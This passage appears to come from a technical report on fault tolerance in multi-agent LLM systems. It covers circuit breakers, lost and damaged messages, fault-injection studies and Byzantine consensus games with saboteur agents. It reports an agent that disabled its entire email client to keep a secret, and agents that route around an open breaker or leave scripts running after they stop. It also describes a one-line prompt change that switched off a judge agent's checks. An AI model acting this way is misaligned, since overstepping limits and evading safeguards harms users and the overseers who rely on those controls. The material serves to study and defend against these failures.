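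Some designs also check the content of what one agent passes to another. Elina describes Maat, in which an ordinary program compares each handoff with a contract, a set of rules the developer wrote for the workflow. In a demonstration, a pricing agent granted a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. The agent's output was well formed, but Maat stopped it before the next agent could write the invoice. A circuit breaker also cuts off agents that keep failing.

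In a separate test, the breaker never opened when all agents were healthy and always opened when one agent failed chronically. Opening it cost about 37% less than continuing to run the failing agent. But these are the two easiest cases, and the test did not include an agent that fails only occasionally, for which the threshold matters most.

A larger test shows how a breaker can do harm. Elina ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, such as hospital triage and insurance claims, with planted errors and agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The breaker, Maat, stopped the work 94 times. Elina reviewed every stop and found that 45 had caught a planted error, 13 had caught another genuine error, one was a justified request for help, and 35 were false alarms.

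The breaker contributed to 22 of those false alarms. It had kept its record of failures from earlier trials, which caused Maat to apply its strictest checks, one of which was defective and rejected correct work. An ordinary breaker can correct an outdated record with a test call, but here the test call would have had to pass the defective check. Developers who use such a breaker should decide when to clear its record, for example at the start of each new task.

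The false alarms also distorted the original results, because the first version of the paper counted many of them as prevented errors. Elina has withdrawn the claim that Maat improved all six workflows. If a false alarm counts as failed work, four of the six did worse with Maat than without it. The cost savings are equally ambiguous, since stopping correct work also saves money.

A contract about discounts and payouts would not end the conversation about the sales report, because no message in that conversation breaks the contract's rules. The developer would have to anticipate the loop and add a rule for it, such as allowing at most five handoffs between the same two agents before one of them delivers a piece of the report. This rule is also a step limit, but its count restarts when the agents make progress, so it is less likely to cut off a long task that is going well.

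### When the agent has another tool

In ordinary software, the developer decides in advance what happens when a breaker is open. Spring Cloud lists three options: another protected call, stored data or an empty result. *Circuit Breaker* suggests queueing a credit card authorisation for later. An LLM agent instead receives an error message and chooses its next action, often from a long list of tools.

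This freedom can be useful. If one search service is down, an agent can use another, and in *TraceFix*, agents with more freedom completed more tasks when tools failed. But suppose a breaker opens because a shop's payment server is overloaded, and the agent then pays through the shop's website instead. The payment still goes to the overloaded server, so the breaker has not protected it. If the first attempt went through before it timed out, the customer also pays twice.

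The breaker should therefore sit directly in front of the payment server, where it catches requests from both the payment tool and the browser. This works only if every route leads to one place that the developer controls. An agent that can pay another way, such as by asking another agent to use a different payment company, can bypass the breaker. Preventing that requires a rule that applies to all payments, whichever tool or server is used.

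Workarounds can also do more damage than the blocked action would have done. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* was under pressure to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the secret was gone. A missing tool resembles an open breaker in that the agent has to find another method or give up. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Elina tested how often agents work around an open breaker.

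The command line is the hardest case, because an agent can use it to do almost anything its other tools do and to start programs that keep running after the agent stops. Ash's two scripts made no model calls, so a limit on Ash's steps or tokens would have stopped Ash and left the scripts running. To end such a loop, the software has to track every process and scheduled job an agent starts and stop them along with the agent.

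## Lost and damaged messages that still look valid

A circuit breaker counts only failures that produce an error, but a message between agents can lose part of its content without producing one. Suppose a planning agent means to tell a purchasing agent, "Order 40 laptops from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday." If the last five words go missing, the rest is still a sensible instruction. The purchasing agent follows it, and the laptops may arrive a month late.

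### How networks detect loss and damage

Computer networks sometimes lose or damage data, and their software repairs most of this before any application notices. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, uses three devices for this, as Eddy (2022) sets out in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*:

- *Sequence numbers*: The sender numbers every byte. If bytes 1 to 500 and 1,001 to 1,500 arrive, the receiver knows that 500 bytes are missing.
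- *Acknowledgements*: The receiver reports the number of the next byte it expects, here 501. The sender transmits again whatever the receiver does not acknowledge.
- *Checksums*: The sender treats the data as a series of 16-bit numbers, adds them up and attaches a code computed from the total. The receiver repeats the sum, and a different result means that something changed on the way.

These checks would catch the missing words if the network had lost them. But the planning agent may have left them out when it wrote the message, or a program may have cut the message to a maximum length before sending it. TCP then numbers the bytes of the shorter text, computes its checksum and delivers it. Every check passes, because the checks only test whether the receiver got what the sender sent.

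*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how network faults reach agents by disturbing the network in 3,600 runs. In 36.0% of these runs, the disturbance had no recorded effect on the messages the agents received. Damaged packets (the small units in which a network carries data) never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. Corrupted content therefore has to come mostly from the software above the network, including the agents.

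### The end-to-end principle

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why a better network cannot solve this kind of problem. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the second computer reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. An error can occur at any of these steps, so a perfect network would remove only one source of error.

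The remedy is to check the finished copy. The second computer reads the copy back from its disk, computes its checksum and compares that with the original's. If the two differ, the program copies the file again. This *end-to-end* check catches errors from every step, so the program needs it no matter how good the network is.

A network at M.I.T. used checksums on every link between its gateways, the computers that pass data from one local network to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

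Checks inside the network are still worth having because they save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Resending single packets is much faster than resending whole files.

The same argument applies to receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but applications had little use for this. They needed to know whether the recipient had acted on the message, which only the recipient could tell them.

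For agents, the principle means that only the endpoints can check meaning, which is harder than checking a file. A checksum can test a copied file because a correct copy is identical to the original, but a correct instruction to the purchasing agent may share almost no words with the user's request. Noticing that the deadline is missing requires understanding both texts, and the purchasing agent often sees only the instruction. A checksum attached by the planning agent's software would reveal that another program had later cut part of the instruction, but not that the planning agent had left out the deadline.

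### Faults injected into agents' messages

Zhou and colleagues also tampered with the agents' messages directly. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which include online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and disturbed three kinds of message. *Requests* are instructions to an agent, *observations* return the result of an action, and *evidence handoffs* pass finished findings to the agent that verifies them or decides.

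In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80.2% of the runs with these faults failed. This is the failure rate once a fault has occurred. The study does not estimate how often such faults occur in practice.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they caused no immediate rejection or stop. The share depended strongly on the type of fault. The examples in the table assume that the worker's full report was "Supplier B: €900 each, delivers Thursday".

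| Fault | Example | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | "Supplier B: €900 each" | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | "Supplier B: €900 each, delivers Monday" | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | Last week's report on supplier B | 10.0% |
| Request not delivered | The worker never hears of the task | 2.3% |
| Evidence not delivered | No report arrives | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | The report arrives too late | 0% |

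When a whole message is missing, the next step usually cannot start, and the software detects the problem. But the next agent can still work from a shortened message. Partial content alone caused 69.6% of the silent failures.

Zhou and colleagues define failure strictly. In one run on a discussion forum, the verifier accepted evidence that was missing three required fields. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. Some of the failures would therefore not have harmed a user who only wanted the answer.

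The most harmful fault also differed between tasks. In one of the three workflows, changed evidence made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Missing evidence made 53.0% of the shopping runs and all of the software repairs fail. The software workflow required explicit evidence for its final decision, whereas the shopping agent had sometimes already completed the action on the website when the fault occurred. A developer therefore cannot rank message faults by severity without knowing how the task uses the information.

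### A second path to the evidence

The workflow mattered more than any other factor in the study. In the *sequential* workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. In the *hierarchical* workflow, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides. The *flat* workflow is the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

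With faults, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. The extra connection explains the difference, as a comparison of lost messages shows:

| Lost message | Is there another way to get the information? | Advantage of flat over sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | No, because the worker never produces the evidence | At most 0.5 percentage points |
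| Observation returned to the workflow | Only if an agent looks again, in either workflow | At most 0.7 points |
| Evidence handoff to the verifier | In the flat workflow, through the direct connection | 66.5 points |

When the evidence arrived altered, the advantage shrank to about 42 points. In these runs, the deciding agent probably received two conflicting reports, which can reveal an error but not which report is right.

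The 53.0% comes from conditions that favoured the flat workflow. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment hit the evidence handoff, the only place where the extra connection helps. That connection also carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault, so the copy was always intact. The result therefore measures the benefit of an undamaged second path. A fault that hit earlier, or hit both paths, would remove most of that benefit.

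A later step in the same workflow can also provide a second path to the lost information. On the website administration tasks, agents query the site repeatedly, so they can sometimes recover from a lost observation. With DeepSeek, 110 sequential and hierarchical runs lost an observation. In 82 of them, a later query returned a table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the evidence handoff failed instead, the agents had already finished querying, and all 110 runs failed.

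Changing the model helped much less than changing the workflow. In 1,408 cases that Zhou and colleagues ran with every model and every workflow, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The gain from the flat workflow is smaller here than in the main experiment, probably because more of the faults occurred before the point where the extra connection begins.

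All three models are fairly small or inexpensive, so the comparison does not show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would help. Still, no model can use evidence it never receives. The choice of model mattered more when the evidence arrived. Among runs that had succeeded without a fault, the flat workflow failed in 36.8% with one model and 61.6% with another, while the other two workflows failed in about 97% with every model.

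The extra connection hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. Since the flat workflow had far fewer failures of other kinds, about half of its failures were silent. A developer who adds a second path can therefore expect fewer failures overall, but a larger share of them will be silent.

### Topology and error amplification

Other studies rank topologies differently. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted mistakes in agents' responses and found that performance fell least in a hierarchical structure, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two others. But their hierarchy has one agent above two others that also talk to each other, while Zhou and colleagues' has a single worker and a single route back. The word "hierarchical" is therefore a poor guide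 to how a collective will handle a fault. It is safer to draw the collective's connections and check, for each message, where else the recipient could get the information.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured the errors that arose without injecting faults. In *independent* teams, the agents work alone, and the system joins their results without comparing them. *Centralised* teams have an orchestrator, *decentralised* teams debate among themselves, and *hybrid* teams have an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

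| Topology | Error amplification | Context omissions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 24.1% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 11.2% | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | Not given | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 8.3% | 46.3% |

Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, about 1.2 times as many, so the amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figure is an estimate, from the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. That makes it hard to interpret for independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages and had no coordination failures by the paper's own count. It also predicts success poorly. Decentralised teams had a higher figure than centralised ones but solved slightly more tasks, and amplification had no statistically significant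 effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors (p = 0.658).

The context omissions are more relevant to the missing deadline. In these errors, an agent fails to use something established earlier that the current step requires. Omissions were rarest in centralised teams, where an orchestrator sees all the agents' results and can notice a gap. Hybrid teams have more connections, but their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

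Delaying a message may also slow a run by more than the delay itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message in ChatDev by one second. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 6.6 seconds. Much of this may be ordinary variation between runs, because the delay does not change what any agent reads and a few very long runs can raise the average.

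### Faulty instructions and obedient models

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults. It defined 15 types and injected them by altering prompts, rewriting agents' outputs, or redirecting messages.

| Place of the fault | Fault types | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan that cannot work; missing constraints or details | Rewriting |
| Memory | Lost conversation history; context cut too short | Rewriting |
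| Reasoning | Invented facts | Rewriting |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; wrong input; malformed call | Rewriting |
| Agents' roles | Two roles mixed together; order to trust another agent blindly | Altered prompt |
| User's instructions | Contradictory; vague | Altered prompt |
| Messages | Returned to sender; sent many times; sent to uninvolved agents | Redirecting |

Jia and colleagues tested these faults on three collectives with two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and measured what share of the tasks each collective solved without a fault it could still solve with one. The faults in the last row did little harm to MetaGPT, a collective that writes software. It still solved more than 93% of those tasks, because ordinary code filters out duplicate and looping messages without having to understand them. The last row's faults could not be tested on the other two collectives, which had no comparable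 messaging component.

Missing constraints, the fault most like the lost deadline, did more damage where the information had only one path. Camel, in which two agents take turns on an online shopping task, kept about 67% of its successes. MetaGPT kept more than 90%, because its agents share a pool of all messages and can look up what a handoff left out. The pool is another example of a second path, though the comparison is rough because the two collectives do different work.

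GPT-5 handled some faults better than DeepSeek-V3. In MetaGPT, it kept 45% of its successes when another agent's output contained invented facts, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-5 did worse in Table-Critic, a collective that answers questions about tables. One agent generates an answer, a judge checks it, and a third agent corrects it if the judge finds an error. Jia and colleagues changed the judge's prompt, instructing it to trust the generator unconditionally, and then put errors into the generator's reasoning. The collective kept only 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5, compared with 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-5 judge usually followed the instruction and let the errors through, while the DeepSeek-V3 judge often objected anyway.

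The result shows a weakness in checks that exist only as a prompt. Table-Critic's loop of checking and correcting kept more than 89% of its successes when the plan was faulty, but a single sentence in the judge's prompt could switch the loop off. A comparison run by an ordinary program does not have this weakness. The result comes from one collective and one pair of older models, so it does not show that stronger models are generally worse at handling faulty instructions. A model that disobeys at random would also be a poor safeguard, since it would ignore correct instructions too.

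Contradictory and vague instructions were also very harmful. MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes, and Table-Critic kept between 17% and 41%. In some runs, an agent noticed the problem but had no way to ask the user. A connection back to the user would let the collective ask the only one who can settle what the user meant.

### Checking the evidence and fetching it again

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in a further 1,098 runs. The first resends undelivered messages and discards duplicates, much as TCP does. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and rereads the information from its source if it does not. Reading is idempotent, so repeating it does not risk duplicates the way repeating an action after a lost reply does.

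The two kinds of protection covered different failures. Resending fixed 72 of the 106 runs that failed without protection, and the evidence check fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% for undelivered and duplicate messages but did little for damaged evidence. The evidence check raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing.

The check was useful even where every run succeeded without it. In the flat workflow, 97.2% of the unprotected runs with a fault accepted wrong evidence at some point, although all of them reached a correct result through the second path. A developer who looked only at final results might have removed the extra connection as unnecessary.

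Checking first and reading again only when something is missing also took two fewer web requests per fault-free run than always reading the information twice, a reduction of 13% to 15%. It did not lower the success rate.

Both remedies need a path to the information that the fault has not affected. The next table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with both kinds of protection as the fault reached further.

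| What the fault affects | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and every attempt to fetch the evidence again | 0 | 18 |
| All paths to the evidence | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are cases of correlated failure. Resending corrupted evidence only produces another corrupted copy, so the agent has to go back to a point before the damage, such as the web page the worker read.

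Another agent can do the checking. Huang and colleagues added an inspector that reviews and corrects messages, and it recovered up to 96.4% of the errors faulty agents made. An inspector can notice things no developer thought to list, but it can also let errors through, as the Table-Critic judge showed.

The evidence check has a different limit, because somebody has to specify in advance what the evidence must contain. If the developer has made a delivery date a required field in every purchase, a program can reject the order for 40 laptops as incomplete. If the deadline appears only in the user's own words, the program cannot detect that the order omits it. The collective can then catch the omission only if an agent compares the order with the user's original request, so the planning agent has to pass that request on with its instructions.

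## Consensus with saboteurs: the Byzantine agreement game

Byzantine fault tolerance also covers groups in which some members deliberately work against the rest, which no agent in the message experiments did. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) of ETH Zurich had groups of LLM agents try to agree on a number while some members secretly tried to prevent agreement.

### Fifty rounds to agree on a number

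Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number and gives a short public reason. The agents then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent benefits more from one number than from another, so the agents only have to coordinate.

A game can end in three ways:

- *Valid consensus*: all honest agents hold the same number, and at least one of them started with it.
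- *Invalid consensus*: the agents vote to stop, but the honest ones hold different numbers or a number that none of them started with.
- *No consensus*: the 50 rounds run out.

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without saboteurs. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents.

| Games without saboteurs | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
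| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that all agents are honest | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that there may be saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

A warning about saboteurs who did not exist made agreement rarer and doubled the time the agents needed. Some of the difference may come from the prompt without the warning, which stated that every agent was honest and added "trust them!"

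In the next experiment, one to four saboteurs joined eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 games for each number of saboteurs. Even one saboteur made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were losses of liveness, in which the game ran out of time. Safety mostly held, since the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result.

This result depends partly on the saboteurs' goal. Their prompt told them to prevent agreement, and they won if time ran out without one. Saboteurs trying to get the group to agree on a particular number might have done more damage to safety.

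The voting rule also helped the saboteurs. Ending the game required votes from two-thirds of all agents, including the saboteurs, whose prompt described voting to continue as "usually best". If every saboteur voted to continue, ending the game took the votes of six of the eight honest agents with one saboteur, seven with two, and all eight with three or four. Classical protocols can require this many votes because their honest components always vote when the protocol specifies. An honest LLM agent may hesitate, and its missing vote then has the same effect as a saboteur's vote to continue.

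The prompt with the warning included a rule that all agents had to propose the same number to win, but elsewhere it required this only of the honest agents. An honest agent that took the rule literally would have waited for the saboteurs to propose the same number too.

### Why the 3f+1 bound still stands

Pease and colleagues' bound requires at least 3f+1 components in total to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Eight honest agents meet it with up to three saboteurs, but a fourth makes a group of 12, one short of the required 13. The agents failed even in groups well within the bound, including groups with no saboteurs.

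This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that a suitable algorithm exists but guarantees nothing about components that follow some other procedure. The honest agents received no algorithm, only the advice to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help. When eight agents start with eight different numbers, there is no majority to follow, so each has to guess which number the others will move to.

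In one respect the game was easier than the classical problem, because a saboteur had to send the same message to everyone. Without contradictory messages, the 3f+1 bound does not apply, and a very short algorithm can do in one round what the agents often failed to do in 50. Every agent announces its starting number, then adopts the median, the middle number of the sorted list. If the list has an even length, it takes the lower of the two middle numbers. All honest agents see the same list, so they get the same median. As long as they outnumber the saboteurs, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest starting numbers. This works even with four saboteurs among 12 agents.

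The median might still be a number that only a saboteur proposed, which would count as invalid in this game. No algorithm can rule that out. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and the algorithm selects 31, the agent that announced 31 may be a saboteur that made the number up and otherwise behaved honestly. Nothing in the messages would reveal this. The game's definition of validity is therefore stricter than what the 3f+1 bound guarantees. This matters little for the results, since most failed games never reached a decision.

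### Discarding the extremes

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical method could help agents in a similar game. The 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Agents saw only the numbers from the previous round, without arguments, and could not vote to stop. All honest agents had to hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds, though not necessarily one of the starting numbers. Some saboteurs pushed for high numbers and others for low ones.

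The method is a *trimming filter*. Before an agent sees the others' numbers, an ordinary program sorts them and discards the f lowest and f highest, where f is the number of saboteurs the developer wants to tolerate. The filter comes from work by Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues in the 1980s on *approximate agreement*, in which honest components only have to end up with values very close to one another.

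Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 21, 22, 24 and 27, which average 22.4, and two saboteurs each add a number. With f = 2, the filter removes four of the seven numbers.

| Saboteurs propose | Numbers left | Average with the filter | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 50 | 22, 24, 27 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 18, 21, 22 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| 26 and 26 | 22, 24, 26 | 24.0 | 23.4 |

In the first two rows, the unfiltered average falls outside the range of the honest numbers. The filter prevents this. If a saboteur's number is higher than every honest one, it must be among the two highest, so it gets discarded. The same applies at the low end. The filter also discards some honest numbers, because it removes numbers based only on their size.

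The first two rows also show what happens when saboteurs send different numbers to different agents. One honest agent may receive 49 and 50 from them while another receives 0 and 1. If each adopts its filtered average, the two agents end up 4 apart, whereas the honest agents started up to 9 apart. Repeating the procedure brings them even closer.

The following table gives the share of games in which all honest agents agreed. Each figure comes from ten games. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random.

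| Temperature | No saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, filter | Four saboteurs, no filter | Four saboteurs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 15 honest agents, the 3f+1 bound allows up to seven saboteurs, so all these settings are within it. The unfiltered figures are very uncertain. With two saboteurs, for example, other experiments in the same paper gave success rates between 20% and 70%. The filter still clearly helped, and giving the agents more time did not make up for its absence. With six saboteurs and no filter, no game succeeded in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

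In a larger experiment at a temperature of 0.5, the filter kept success near 100% even with more than seven saboteurs. The bound means only that, with that many saboteurs, for any algorithm there is some strategy that can defeat it, and these saboteurs used a weak one. They had not been told about the filter, and they pushed towards the extremes, where it removes numbers.

Part of the improvement is unrelated to saboteurs. When Anand and Pappas set f to 6 in games without any, success rose from 60% to 100%. Removing six numbers from each end of a list of 15 leaves at most three, so the agents had little left to disagree about. Developers can therefore safely set f somewhat too high. However, the classical proof assumes that each component computes its next number by a fixed rule, such as taking the average. Here a language model chose the number, so the 100% is an experimental result and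 not a guarantee. The filter added little in a second network, where agents heard only from their neighbours but mostly agreed without it.

### What trimming cannot do

Trimming only works on answers that can be ordered, such as numbers. If three agents propose PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB as a project's database, none of these is the highest or lowest.

It also requires a reliable upper limit on the number of saboteurs. If a third saboteur joins the example above and all three propose 50, discarding the two highest numbers leaves one 50 on the list. The developer can't just choose a very large f, because the filter needs at least 2f+1 numbers to have any left.

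Finally, a saboteur can stay inside the honest range. In the last row of the example, both saboteurs propose 26, one of their numbers remains after filtering, and the filtered average is further from the honest average than the unfiltered one. A saboteur could also change its number every round to keep the others moving. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that trimming only partly restored agreement in a similar game when the saboteur was a model trained for the task.

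### Scoring answers that have no order

Most agents work on texts, programs or plans. One way to apply classical methods to these is to score each answer, since scores, unlike the answers themselves, have an order. The proposals differ mainly in who does the scoring.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses separate evaluator agents. Each evaluator rates every answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic, so a rating is a point in five-dimensional space. The system combines the ratings by their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median. In one example, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a saboteur scored it 0. The average was 79, but the geometric median corresponded to a score of 88.

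In this example, the system still selected a correct answer with six saboteurs alongside the eight honest evaluators. With seven, it selected the sabotaged answer. The test was fairly easy because the sabotaged answer contained advertising and altered numbers, which the honest evaluators noticed. They were worse at telling honest answers apart, giving one wrong answer 83 points and one correct answer only 56. The geometric median limits the influence of dishonest scores, but it doesn't correct mistakes made by honest evaluators.

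*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests another method, which relies on the agents' own confidence. Each agent states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then adopts the answer with the highest average confidence. The paper reports that this can work with six faulty agents out of seven, far beyond the classical bound. But each test used only ten questions, chosen because strong models answered them well and weak models badly. When every agent could communicate with every other, the group got 90% of the mathematics questions right but only 30% of the questions about safe behaviour.

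A second version got all of them right. It measures confidence from the model's internal activity, using a classifier trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This is closer to checking the answers than to voting on them, and it works only if the developer can access the internals of every agent's model.

The flaw in self-reported confidence is that a saboteur can lie about it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, had saboteurs give wrong answers and always report a confidence of 1.0. They compared the self-reported method with their own, in which the receiver judges:

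1. Each agent writes an answer and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores all the answers it receives, and also its own.
3. It discards up to f answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the worst.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the remaining ones, and the process repeats.

In the test with the most capable model, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on math competition problems alongside three saboteurs. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 10% of the problems when agents reported their own confidence, and on 93% when the receivers judged it instead. The honest agents had solved every problem before they read anyone else's answers, so even the better method lowered their accuracy somewhat, and in this test they would have done best to ignore one another.

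With three saboteurs, the 3f+1 bound would require ten agents, and this group had only seven. The bound does not apply because it concerns values that a receiver can't check, like another processor's clock reading, whereas a capable model can check a solution to a mathematics problem. The method therefore depends on the receiver's judgement. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give low scores to correct answers and discard them. The method also requires many model calls, with seven agents needing 91 for six rounds on a single problem.

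Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried a method closer to trimming in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. They converted each agent's answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and accepted only answers whose embeddings were near the centre of the group. The saboteurs gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind it.

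This filter failed because honest agents explain themselves in different ways. It accepted answers up to an angle of 0.65 radians from the centre. A tenth of the honest answers were more than 0.99 radians away, while the typical distance of the sabotaged answers was between 0.58 and 0.85. About 90% of the sabotaged answers designed to avoid detection passed. The sabotaged answers were again within the honest range, which is wide for free text. A stricter output format made the honest answers about twenty times more alike without bringing the sabotaged ones closer. Developers who want to detect outliers should therefore have agents fill in fixed fields where possible. Comparing the wording of the answers also worked much better than comparing their embeddings.

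### Larger and newer models

The models in both number games were small even when the studies appeared, so their success rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Stronger models seem to agree more easily. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents chose between two meaningless options and could see everyone else's choices. Agreement became unlikely in groups of more than about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, about 80 with GPT-4o and about 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo.

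The more recent *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) adds conflicting interests. It connected 36 agents in a network and gave them 50 rounds to choose the same colour, red or blue. Half would earn 20 pence for agreeing on red and 15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. If even one agent chose differently, nobody earned anything. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. The table shows in how many of 30 games GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement.

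| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents with many connections | 28 | 30 |
| Local connections mixed with random ones | 23 | 30 |
| Nine close-knit groups of four | 0 | 18 |

That makes 129 of 180 games. Six older open models played the same six versions and agreed in only two of 1,080 games. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its preferred colour and followed the majority of its neighbours much more readily. Its messages also passed on information about agents further away.

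Following the majority fails in the close-knit groups. Once all four members of a group have chosen red, each of them sees mostly red neighbours and has no reason to change, even if the rest of the network is blue. A better model did not solve this problem when agents had no way to send messages. Readiness to follow others helps a group agree, but it can also make an honest agent give up a correct answer.

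These games had no saboteurs. The mathematics test by Lee and colleagues is the closest to a Byzantine game on a recent large model, but it included only one kind of sabotage. The task also differs because agents can check a solution to a mathematics problem, whereas in the agreement game no number from 0 to 50 is more correct than another.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

If a developer only needs a group of agents to settle on one answer, an ordinary program can collect one proposal from each agent, select the median or the most common one, and announce the result. The program can ignore proposals that arrive after a deadline, so no agent can stall the group by voting to continue. If one machine is not reliable enough, several can run a classical consensus protocol, as databases do.

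Language models can even help write the protocol. *The End of Consensus Research? (2026)* describes experiments in which GPT-6.1 Sol, working as a coding agent, searched for new consensus protocols. Engineers can test a protocol written as code before they use it, and the code then follows the same rules every time, whereas the agents in the number games had to improvise a protocol in every round.

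This arrangement secures agreement, but the agreed answer may still be wrong. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) measured agreement and correctness separately, using models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families and no saboteurs. Groups had to decide how many workers a business needed in each of three roles, and each agent knew one fact that the others did not. In the harder of two tasks, two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another was that an added contract had been cancelled. The agents exchanged estimates for ten rounds, and a program took the median for each role as the group's decision.

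In some runs, agents sent their estimates with an explanation, and in others they sent only the numbers. Gao counted a decision as right if it was within one worker of the correct answer for every role. The agents agreed if their estimates differed by no more than one worker for any role. The table gives the results for the harder task, with 240 runs in each column.

| Outcome | With explanations | Numbers only |
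|---|---|---|
| Right decision, agents agree | 38.3% | 0.4% |
| Right decision, agents disagree | 30.0% | 0.4% |
| Wrong decision, agents agree | 3.3% | 15.4% |
| Wrong decision, agents disagree | 28.3% | 83.8% |

The median always produced a decision, but that decision was right in 68% of the runs where agents sent explanations and in less than 1% of the runs where they sent only numbers. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness when agents sent only numbers, since 37 of the 38 groups that agreed were wrong, compared with 8 of the 100 that agreed when agents sent explanations.

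Disagreement was not always a bad sign either. In 72 runs with explanations, the median was right even though the agents still disagreed. Nobody had asked them to agree, so this was not a failure to follow instructions. Results also varied greatly by model. With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents all agreed on a correct decision in all 40 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents did so in only five.

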